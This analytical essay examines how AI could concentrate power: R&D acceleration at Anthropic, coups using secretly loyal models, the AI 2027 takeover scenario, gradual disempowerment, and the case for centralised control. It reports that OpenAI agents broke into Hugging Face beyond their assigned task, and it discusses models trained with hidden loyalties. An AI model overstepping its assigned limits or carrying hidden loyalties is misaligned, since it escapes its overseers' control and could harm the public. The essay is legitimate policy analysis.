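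Anthropic based its estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports two weaknesses that Anthropic acknowledges: developers have no standard method for such measurements, and it is risky to have AI evaluate work that AI produced. The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The Decoder reports that Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit, because human code review has become a bottleneck.

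METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, has more direct evidence about pace. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

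Employees gave far higher numbers in informal polls, where those using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. A person who works much faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, partly because experiments still need compute. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that research labour would have to speed up about fivefold to double the overall pace of AI progress.

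Doubling its pace would let Anthropic pull away only if its rivals had not sped up as well. METR examined one company, and Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI is automating its research too. In March 2026, the top models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on a ranking based on users' votes (Stanford HAI, 2026). With a 22-point gap, users would prefer the first model to the fourth about 53% of the time, so the leaders were if anything closer together than in late 2024.

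AI progress has already sped up once without one developer pulling away. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index, across all developers, began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The new methods spread, and the leading companies stayed close.

Public rankings can't rule out a gap between unreleased models, though. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when its internal models are included. The article quotes Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, "not inevitable".

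### From a lead to dominance

A developer that got 8 or 64 times ahead would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could use that lead to dominate everyone else. Nobody knows how large a lead this would take, and no formula converts a score on a capability index into military strength.

Cotra describes two ways it could happen. The police and armed forces might need AI to defend against AI, and only the leading developer's might be good enough. If the developer had trained that AI to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, the state would depend on systems that took orders from someone else. Alternatively, the developer could keep its best AI to itself and use it to design weapons that threatened even the US military.

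In both cases the developer's advantage in AI research has to carry over into other fields. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in AI's ability to improve algorithms could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the broader skills that matter to the economy. A model that is very good at making training runs cheaper may be only somewhat better at making missiles, which also requires factories, materials and tests. The government could step in while the advantage is still carrying over, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. A commenter on Cotra's essay thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state.

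*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, is a well-known story of such dominance and may itself have influenced events. In its darker ending, an AI system called Consensus-1 holds the advantage instead of the people who built it. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons and kills nearly everyone.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet cancer and ageing are cured by 2029 in the same scenario, and Buterin reasons that a world with such medicine would be much harder to infect. He suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection by a factor of 3, and stronger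 immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce spread 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading.

He expects defenders to do well against hacking and propaganda too. If everyone has AI that finds security flaws, software developers can fix the flaws before releasing their code. People could use AI loyal to them to check what another AI was trying to make them believe. Even imperfect defences might deter an AI that already had a strong position to lose, if they gave its attack a good chance of partly failing.

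A reasonable reply in the scenario's favour is that all of this requires a strong runner-up. Buterin writes that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors and filters. That is plausible if the second strongest is half as capable, but much less so if it is 64 times weaker. Buterin himself thinks defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. The runner-up also has to be on the defenders' side. Cotra warns that American and Chinese military AI systems with goals their makers didn't intend might cooperate against both governments, as they do in *AI 2027*.

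Slow institutions also make the scenario more plausible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares faster technology to a slowdown in everything that doesn't speed up with it. It cites the key American meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine, which took place almost a month after the trial results. AI might design a better air filter in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to pay for millions of them and install them. Buterin agrees that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timeline, and says his argument gets stronger the longer powerful AI takes to arrive.

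Buterin is right that a lead doesn't automatically turn into dominance, but it's unclear whether anyone would build the defences in time. His argument also assumes that security forces don't all rely on the leading AI, that this AI can't hack every defence at once, and that it doesn't control what people read. Governments can influence all three. His example is governments that get lazy and all depend on the company Palantir instead of choosing locally developed and open-source technology.

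### Cotra's two remedies

Keeping several companies at the same level could stop any one of them from getting too far ahead. Cotra considers this hard to engineer, and she worries that a tighter race would leave developers less time to make their systems safe. She is more interested in requiring developers to sell to anyone the models they use internally, and in requiring them to train models to obey the law instead of the company.

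The sales rule addresses the reason a lead grows. If rivals can do research with the leader's best model, everyone speeds up at about the same time, and the ratio between developers stays roughly the same. Rivals could also learn from the model's answers, which raises k. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend keeping frontier AI available to many parties, both within and across countries.

But buying access to a model doesn't provide the compute to use it on the leader's scale. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at once on its most-used internal platform, and few customers could run that many. If capability doubled every month, a developer that used a model privately for two months before selling it would also gain a fourfold lead. The rule would force a developer to choose between selling a dangerous model and not using it at all, even for safety research. Selling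 to "anyone" would also conflict with export controls like those the US government imposed on Anthropic. And by narrowing the lead, the rule would bring back some of the racing that Cotra wants to avoid.

A model that obeys the law would not reduce its developer's lead, but it would limit what the developer could do with that lead. The model would refuse to help a chief executive stage a coup or hack a rival, which removes some of the worst uses of a decisive strategic advantage. The developer could still decide who gets access and at what price, since both are usually legal. The protection also depends on the law itself. A government that could rewrite the law at will would gain an obedient tool, and a model sold worldwide would need a rule for which country's law applied. Cotra therefore adds internal controls, so that neither the chief executive nor anyone else could secretly train the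 model to behave differently.

Both rules would need an outside body to check that developers complied. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that such a body could learn things a company doesn't publish. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic had invited METR in and had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. An inspector enforcing Cotra's rules would need access that the company couldn't refuse and the right to disclose violations over its objections.

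## What happens to power when rulers no longer need people's cooperation

A developer or government with a large lead in AI would still need a way to rule people, and until now ruling has required many people's cooperation. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, argues that AI may end this dependence. Dean Ball works at OpenAI on a team that studies how a free society could adapt to AI. He writes that states hold power through soldiers, police and officials, whom they pay with taxes on what people earn and produce. All of these people can refuse to cooperate. But machines could replace soldiers, AI could do the officials' work, and data centres' output could provide the revenue. A government would then have much less reason to bargain with the public.

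Refusals to cooperate have sometimes decided who rules. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Most refusals are less dramatic, such as when officials delay orders they dislike, workers strike, or taxpayers hide income.

Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rights that exist only on paper. He thinks elections could continue while voters lost their influence. He proposes a balance of power in which no actor or small group can dominate the rest. He also fears a world where any malicious individual could easily harm thousands of people, so he doesn't want power spread as widely as possible. Ball was writing in a personal capacity and not for OpenAI, which would be one of the powers to balance.

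Power could become concentrated if someone deliberately seizes it, if governments and companies lose their reason to invest in people, or if people lose influence without anyone planning it. These routes require different amounts of automation.

### Seizing power with loyal AI

A coup requires the least cooperation. The plotters need enough force to take the main centres of government, and they need everyone else to stay out of the way. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Extreme power concentration* that a few battalions have sometimes managed this by persuading other forces not to intervene. Mature democracies almost never have coups, presumably in part because too many people would refuse to join one.

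With AI, plotters might not need to persuade anyone. A government could openly train its military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law. Insiders at a developer could secretly make a model loyal to themselves, and that model could build the same loyalty into the models it helped to develop. A foreign government or a company with a big advantage in hacking could take over or disable many military systems at once. The person who gains power might be a president, a chief executive or a foreign leader, and none of them would have to automate the rest of the economy first.

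Each soldier in an army of 10,000 people can separately refuse an order. Copies of one AI model tend to respond alike, so 10,000 drones running the same model would be likely to all obey or all refuse. People plotting to seize power could therefore use the whole force if they had successfully tampered with the model, but none of it if the model reliably refused unlawful orders.

The best time to stop such a coup is before the military deploys the AI. Inspectors could check how developers trained it and test it for hidden loyalties, and the law could require several people to approve any major operation. After deployment, anyone who wanted to stop the plotters would need force of their own. Even a successful coup would leave its leaders well short of controlling AI everywhere. As 80,000 Hours points out, no institution today makes all the important decisions, so seizing one government might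 be only a step towards that kind of control.

### When people stop being a good investment

Power could also become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten a government's hold on power, by voting or by other means. The "intelligence curse" is what happens when AI removes the financial reason.

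To illustrate, suppose that educating someone costs the state C and raises that person's lifetime earnings by W, which the state taxes at rate t. Let V be the political value of the education to the people in power, in money, including votes they win and unrest they avoid. Paying for the education is in their interest when

tW + V > C

If the education costs the state $100,000 and adds $500,000 to earnings taxed at 30%, the state gets back $150,000 and profits even if V is zero. If competition from AI cuts the gain in earnings to $200,000, the state gets back only $60,000, and V has to exceed $40,000 for the spending to continue.

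Drago and Laine expect W to collapse as automation spreads from junior jobs to senior ones. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work better for $10,000 a year, which would save a company at least 80%. Companies would stop hiring juniors before they fired anyone, and later systems would replace managers. Drago and Laine accept that parents may still want human teachers, but argue that the state will have no incentive to fund the schools. The winners would be AI developers, the owners of land, energy, chips and robots, and governments that could fund themselves by taxing them.

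Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country throughout that period. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think that rulers spend on welfare when they believe their survival depends on it.

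Neither ruler needed his people's taxes much, so the difference must have come largely from V. The word "curse" therefore overstates what the comparison shows. When a ruler has no financial reason to treat people well, they depend on his political reasons, which may or may not be enough. But being treated well isn't the same as having influence, since Omanis got their hospitals from a sultan they couldn't vote out.

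Norway is a more hopeful case. It gets about 30% of state revenue from oil, according to Drago and Laine, and it has remained a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and most of its revenue still comes from other sources.

*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, overstates the comparison with oil states. It counts Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to believe given Oman's record on child mortality. Its advice that citizens should get the tax into law now is better, because governments may have less reason to help them later.

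Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop the rest of the economy, and they still need people to run the army and the civil service. As a warning sign, Drago and Laine suggest watching how much of a state's revenue comes from companies instead of people. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia got about 75% of its revenue from oil. The signal is ambiguous, because a government might also raise corporate taxes to spend more on its citizens.

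Most paid work would have to disappear before the intelligence curse took full effect, which gives people more time to respond than a coup would. Drago and Laine reject the view that the curse is inevitable. They want stronger democratic institutions, and they want developers to build tools that make people more productive and, later, AI that answers to individual users. The hardest obstacle they identify is competition between states. A country that taxed AI heavily to give everyone an income could fall behind one that spent the money on more AI.

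### Losing influence without anyone taking it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence even without a plot or a selfish elite. They say AI could weaken both people's deliberate means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the influence people have simply because institutions can't function without them.

Companies that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that waited for people to decide. Workers who lost their wages would also have less influence as customers. AI would produce more of what people read and watch, and governments would use it to administer and police. These changes would reinforce each other, since economic power affects politics and culture, and both affect who gets rich.

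Each step could look sensible to the person taking it, and every AI system could do exactly what its operator asked, such as cutting costs for a company or processing claims for a ministry. Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't think that making individual systems obedient would be enough to keep people from losing influence over the whole arrangement.

The process might begin while people still work alongside AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, warns that teams of humans and AI assistants could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output didn't reflect human values very well. Important work could then drift from those values before AI did any of it on its own.

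It is unclear whether power would go to the few people who own the most AI or be scattered among thousands of automated companies that nobody really directs. The second outcome would be bad for most people, but it wouldn't be central control. Gradual disempowerment therefore gives more reason to expect the public to lose influence than to expect any particular group to gain it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. In them, the public only looks on, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance, such as the Luddite machine-breaking of 1811–1812 and the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising, and screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the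 United States to diverge because their institutions differ so much. Europe's job protections and social security, for instance, might absorb some of the shock.

These examples are only partly reassuring. The machine-breakers had little lasting success, as Jedlička largely accepts. Screenwriters could bargain because studios needed their scripts, and they would lose that leverage if AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help security forces contain unrest. So resistance probably has a better chance early on, while employers and governments still need the people resisting. Jedlička's objection works well against the claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but less well against the claim that it is the default path.

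Handing work to AI doesn't by itself permanently disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A ministry with enough trained staff to pay benefits without its AI system could switch the system off. If it had dismissed those staff ten years earlier, its legal right to do so would be of little use. People could intervene at many points on this route, but each intervention has drawbacks, and the public would have no obvious culprit to organise against.

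### Whether controllable workers mean central control

A more general argument, made in 2023, is that AI centralises power by default because AI workers are much easier to control than human ones. Employers can pay, persuade or threaten a person, but a developer can choose everything an AI system sees, test thousands of instructions on copies that won't remember them, decide what its training rewards, and alter its internal workings directly. AI has no legal right to object to any of this. Research on controlling AI is also easier, because researchers can restore a model to its original state after each experiment.

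Control over AI is also cheap to scale. Spending $50 million to make one employee perfectly obedient would be a terrible investment. If the same sum made a model obedient and the model ran as a million copies, the cost would be $50 a copy. Because the best models are very expensive to train, this argument implies that large, rich organisations will get most of these obedient workers.

A July 2026 incident weakened the premise that rulers could rely on AI instead of people's cooperation. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball sees this as evidence that agents can act beyond their assigned tasks and build on each other's discoveries in ways their operators did not foresee. Developers have powerful ways to influence AI, but they evidently can't yet rely on it to behave as intended.

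Several parties may share control of an AI. A developer trains the model, a customer tells it what to do, and a cloud company may own the machines it runs on. If the model is open-weight, the customer can also retrain it. Easily controlled AI gives power to whoever can use these controls, so it produces central control only if very few people can use them.

Splitting control among several parties helps only if each can stop the AI and none can direct it alone. Suppose each of three parties has an independent 10% chance of being willing to back a coup. If the AI acts only when all three approve, the chance that all are willing is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If any one of them can direct the AI alone, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Badly divided control could therefore be more dangerous than control by one party. Real parties also aren't independent, since they may share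 a government, a grievance or a supplier. The developer has an advantage over the others because it can change the model before they see it.

### Why obedient AI raises this risk

Researchers call an AI system aligned, in the narrow sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Alignment is meant to prevent AI from pursuing goals of its own and taking power from people. But it would also make AI more useful to a person who wanted to take power, because that person couldn't carry out a plan with a system that kept pursuing something else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this tension for future AI that is better than humans at practically all intellectual work.

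Unreliable AI might even deter some plotters, who would worry that it could turn on them. But this protection works only if they recognize the risk. An overconfident ruler could give weapons to AI that seemed loyal and then lose control of it, so a failed attempt to concentrate power could end in the AI takeover that alignment is supposed to prevent.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a tradeoff rather than a strict dilemma, because alignment could in principle make AI safer without making it easier to misuse. For instance, an AI system might reliably carry out its operators' ordinary instructions but refuse to help them overthrow a government. However, they think many current alignment techniques, and the improvements they can foresee, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They suggest reducing that risk through robustness, control methods and especially good governance.

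Much of the tension comes from the phrase "designers or users". A developer may want its model to refuse a general's order, while the general wants it to obey. Both outcomes could count as alignment, but they distribute power very differently. Better alignment research can't settle whether the model should follow the developer or the general.

### What could preserve people's leverage

Cotra also recommends training AI to follow the law. There is some evidence that this could work, since developers already train models to refuse many requests from users. But anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model, so it is only a hope that these refusals would survive an owner who wanted to remove them. Audits can look for secret loyalties, but 80,000 Hours warns that even rigorous testing may miss them. Governments may also reject limits that a supplier puts on its models, as the Pentagon's dispute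 with Anthropic suggests.

There is good evidence that several developers can stay close to the frontier, at least so far. Whether that would prevent a coup depends on what the security forces buy. Ten competing developers would offer little protection if one of them supplied the model in every drone. It would be safer to use different models for the weapons and for the systems that authorise their use, provided that no single developer or official could alter both. Outside supervision also carries a risk, since giving the government more power over developers could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

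Keeping humans in the chain of command has the strongest historical support. But the people who refused in Moscow in 1991 were armed, could see what was happening, and were hard to replace. One officer who approves hundreds of AI recommendations an hour has little in common with them. Militaries will also want to remove people from decisions where seconds matter, but sending troops into the capital is rarely such a decision. A rule that many people must approve any use of force at home would barely hinder an army in a war with another country, and it would apply where a coup is most likely to need people's cooperation.

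People could also keep their incomes and votes after they stop earning wages. Democracies pay pensions to millions of people who have stopped working, and it surely helps that pensioners vote. Those governments still rely on younger workers, so this doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, but in 2016 the governor roughly halved it when the state was short of money. People could probably defend shares they owned outright more easily than a payment that politicians set each year.

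Property rights and election results protect people only if someone enforces them. A court can rule that the shares belong to their owners, and a president can lose an election, but officials and police have to act on the result. If AI does their work and obeys only the president, the public will lose that protection too.

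## The argument that safety requires central control

Some people who worry about rulers with obedient AI worry even more about dangerous AI in everybody's hands. If a model could help a lone attacker start a pandemic, somebody would have to keep it from every such attacker in every country, and perhaps only a very powerful body could do that. The argument has five steps:

1. Some future AI will help almost anyone who has it to cause mass harm.
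2. Defences will not keep up.
3. Governments or developers must therefore restrict access to that AI.
4. A restriction works only if somebody enforces it, including against people and countries that reject it.
5. Enforcement on that scale takes concentrated power, so a single body must control the most capable AI.

Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps held, would give the whole chain only a 33% chance. A 33% chance could still justify expensive precautions because the possible harm is so large, but it wouldn't show that safety requires a single controller.

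### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known source of this reasoning is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mainly by luck.

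His example is an alternative history in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough to make a nuclear weapon. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In the alternative history, secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have found the same method, and no government could have eliminated glass.

Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition". States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everybody condemns, or solve coordination problems between countries that affect their vital interests. And among billions of people with very different motives, a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely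 likely unless the world gets far enough out of this condition. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

His general remedy for attacks by individuals is policing that catches the preparations in real time. He imagines everyone wearing cameras and microphones around the neck, with AI monitoring the recordings and officials checking anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. For dangers that come from states, such as weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first, his remedy is strong global governance, because a government that watches its citizens closely is no less likely to attack its neighbours.

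Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He also doesn't say whether so much surveillance or global authority would be worth having overall, so citing the paper as a recommendation of central control overstates his position.

### Testing the five steps

The best public evidence that AI can turn people with little skill into capable attackers comes from hacking. Anyone can download Kimi K3, an AI model that has completed a simulated break-in. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets such as hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

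But the harm each attack does also matters. In one of Bostrom's examples, five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb, and most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Most network break-ins do less damage than either, so AI's success at hacking doesn't establish that it can help almost anyone cause mass death.

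If such a technology did arrive, a modest restriction might achieve very little, which is a point in favour of strict enforcement. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use the technology whatever the punishment, which is over 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose that 10,000 people are willing and able to attack, and that the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to be 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000. Halving the number of attackers then cuts the risk by only about 7.5%, because it helps only if more than 5,000 are needed. (Bostrom gets 5% or 10% from similar reasoning.) Even cutting the number to 100 only halves the risk.

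Whether defences can keep up depends largely on timing. In their letter, the companies also pointed out that AI is giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Suppose open-weight models gain a new hacking ability six months after the leading developer's model does. If software makers can fix the exposed flaws in three months, the developer only has to hold its model back for a while, and no worldwide policing is needed. If the fixes take five years, a voluntary delay won't be enough. Biology looks worse for defenders, because an attacker needs only one weapon that works, while defenders would have to install physical protection against every weapon that advanced AI could easily design.

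A restriction can be much narrower than control of all frontier AI. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people wouldn't own the machines themselves. Neither measure requires a single AI developer. But narrow limits don't always work, because a model that can find flaws to fix can also find flaws to exploit, and users sometimes get around models' refusals.

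Developers can enforce limits on their own customers but not on rivals or people who have downloaded a model's weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes three ways for states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists: tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and giving AI companies incentives to detect and prevent malicious use. Tracking chips works as long as dangerous models need many of them. But the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling, and if a model that could design a pathogen eventually ran on a laptop, enforcers would have to watch laptops. That could lead to something like the neck-worn cameras Bostrom describes.

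Even that wouldn't require one body to control AI. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom gives part of the credit for keeping the number so low to international treaties and efforts against proliferation, which no world government enforced. His case for stronger policing covers only acts that a very large majority rejects, so an enforcer could stop people from making pathogens without deciding who may use AI for medicine, business or politics. He does write that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a rescue plan on everybody would "theoretically" be satisfactory. Dominance is therefore one possible way to enforce a restriction. Anyone claiming that it is the only way would have to show that several enforcers would fail where one would succeed, and anyone recommending it would also have to show that the dominant power wouldn't do comparable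 harm.

Bostrom's best reason for building up power early is that a dangerous discovery might spread within hours or days, while a surveillance system takes years to build. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He acknowledges that any later government could then use it for oppression.

### Two restrictions in 2026

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos, which it said was better than humans at some cybersecurity and offensive hacking tasks. It gave the model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. These partners could look for flaws in their own products before attackers had a comparable model, and everyone else depended on them for the fixes.

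The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites early June reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, was using Mythos to find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. If so, restricting access to Mythos to keep it from attackers also gave the US government a better tool for attacking foreign networks.

When Anthropic treated some abilities as too consequential for an ordinary product launch, it accepted that someone should restrict access but kept the decision about release for itself. The Cairo Review overstates this concession when it contends that Anthropic accepted the central premise behind state control. The article is right that the next question is who should decide, and by June the government had restricted Fable 5, a related model that Anthropic had offered to the public.

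In July Anthropic was more open about discoveries its researchers had made with Mythos. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this was the best time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, and public attacks would show which of the new methods deserved trust. He said this would not hold if AI undermined all of the hard mathematical problems on which those methods rely.

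The next findings did affect systems in use. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Both companies strengthened safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

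A few others learned more than the public did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, said that AI companies had briefed him, and he hinted in public at which systems to worry about (Gongora, *Digital security*). Eight large technology companies backed the NSA's call for faster upgrades, though it isn't clear how many of them knew the details. Investors had to guess, and Bitcoin plunged while cybersecurity shares soared (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

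The case for withholding these findings is fairly good, because safer replacements already exist and people need time to install them. The weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards. Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, told reporters that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain's national timetable runs to 2035, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

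Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain a matter of national security. That should reassure most people, but it also means intelligence agencies are the most likely users. The agencies that know the details could in principle exploit systems that others haven't upgraded yet. There is no public evidence that any has done so.

No single body controlled the research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their work on cryptography. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) says their statement suggests they were still running tests. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Outsiders can't tell how much of the companies' restraint was voluntary.

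Two rivals found weaknesses independently, so others probably can too. They point out in their statement that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research. Bostrom likewise regards censorship as a stopgap at best. Temporary secrecy may be enough for cryptography, where it has to last only until people have replaced the old systems, but it would be much less useful for information about a pathogen for which nobody had a defence.

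### The case for and against one national project

A central project would go much further than these restrictions. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast the same year that the US government would eventually run such a project.

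*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) gives arguments on both sides. One project could pool resources and would give thieves fewer places to attack. If four developers each had an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 34%, compared with 10% for a single project with the same security. The government might also protect one project better. But it could help to protect several developers instead, and foreign spies would put more effort into attacking a single project that held everything.

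A single project would also end the race between Western companies, so its leaders could pause to fix a safety problem without a domestic rival overtaking them. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Hadshar and Davidson think faster American progress might widen the lead and so reduce the pressure to race, but might also prompt China to speed up. Bureaucracy could instead slow the project, which would help with safety if China didn't catch up.

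Forethought, the research organisation that published Hadshar and Davidson's work, says in its summary that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They would rather people improve both options, a single project and several competing ones, than try to make a single project more likely.

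*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but proposes seven safety features for a project that does so, based partly on interviews with experts. A board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The project would also stop at formal checkpoints unless it could make a positive case that continuing was safe. The other four features are internal audits, limits on how far AI may speed up the project's own research, a team that plans for foreign threats and internal power grabs, and work on verifying international agreements.

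The remaining feature is a set of channels for reporting danger and dissent. Hastings-Woodhouse would model the emergency channel on CRITIC, the system American agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

Most of these features guard against accidents more than against misuse by the people in charge. The board could restrain a president only if the president obeyed it. Today a researcher who objects to a company's decisions can leave for a competitor and keep working at the frontier. A single national project would remove that option within the country.

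Foreign governments might act against the project before they could see how well it was governed. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, warns that a state's bid for a monopoly on the most powerful AI would invite sabotage. Rivals would have reason to stop the project whether or not the state could control its AI, since losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would leave the rivals' survival dependent on the state's goodwill. Their methods could range from covert cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres.

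Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. Deterrence could still fail if a government mistook ordinary training for a bid for dominance, or discovered a real bid too late. A private developer that got far enough ahead might provoke the same response, but a government project that openly sought dominance would leave rivals in much less doubt about its purpose.

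The strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues propose also shows that one can accept most of the safety argument without accepting that safety requires central control. They want strict measures to keep weapons-grade AI from terrorists, but they expect rival states to carry out those measures while continuing to hold each other in check.

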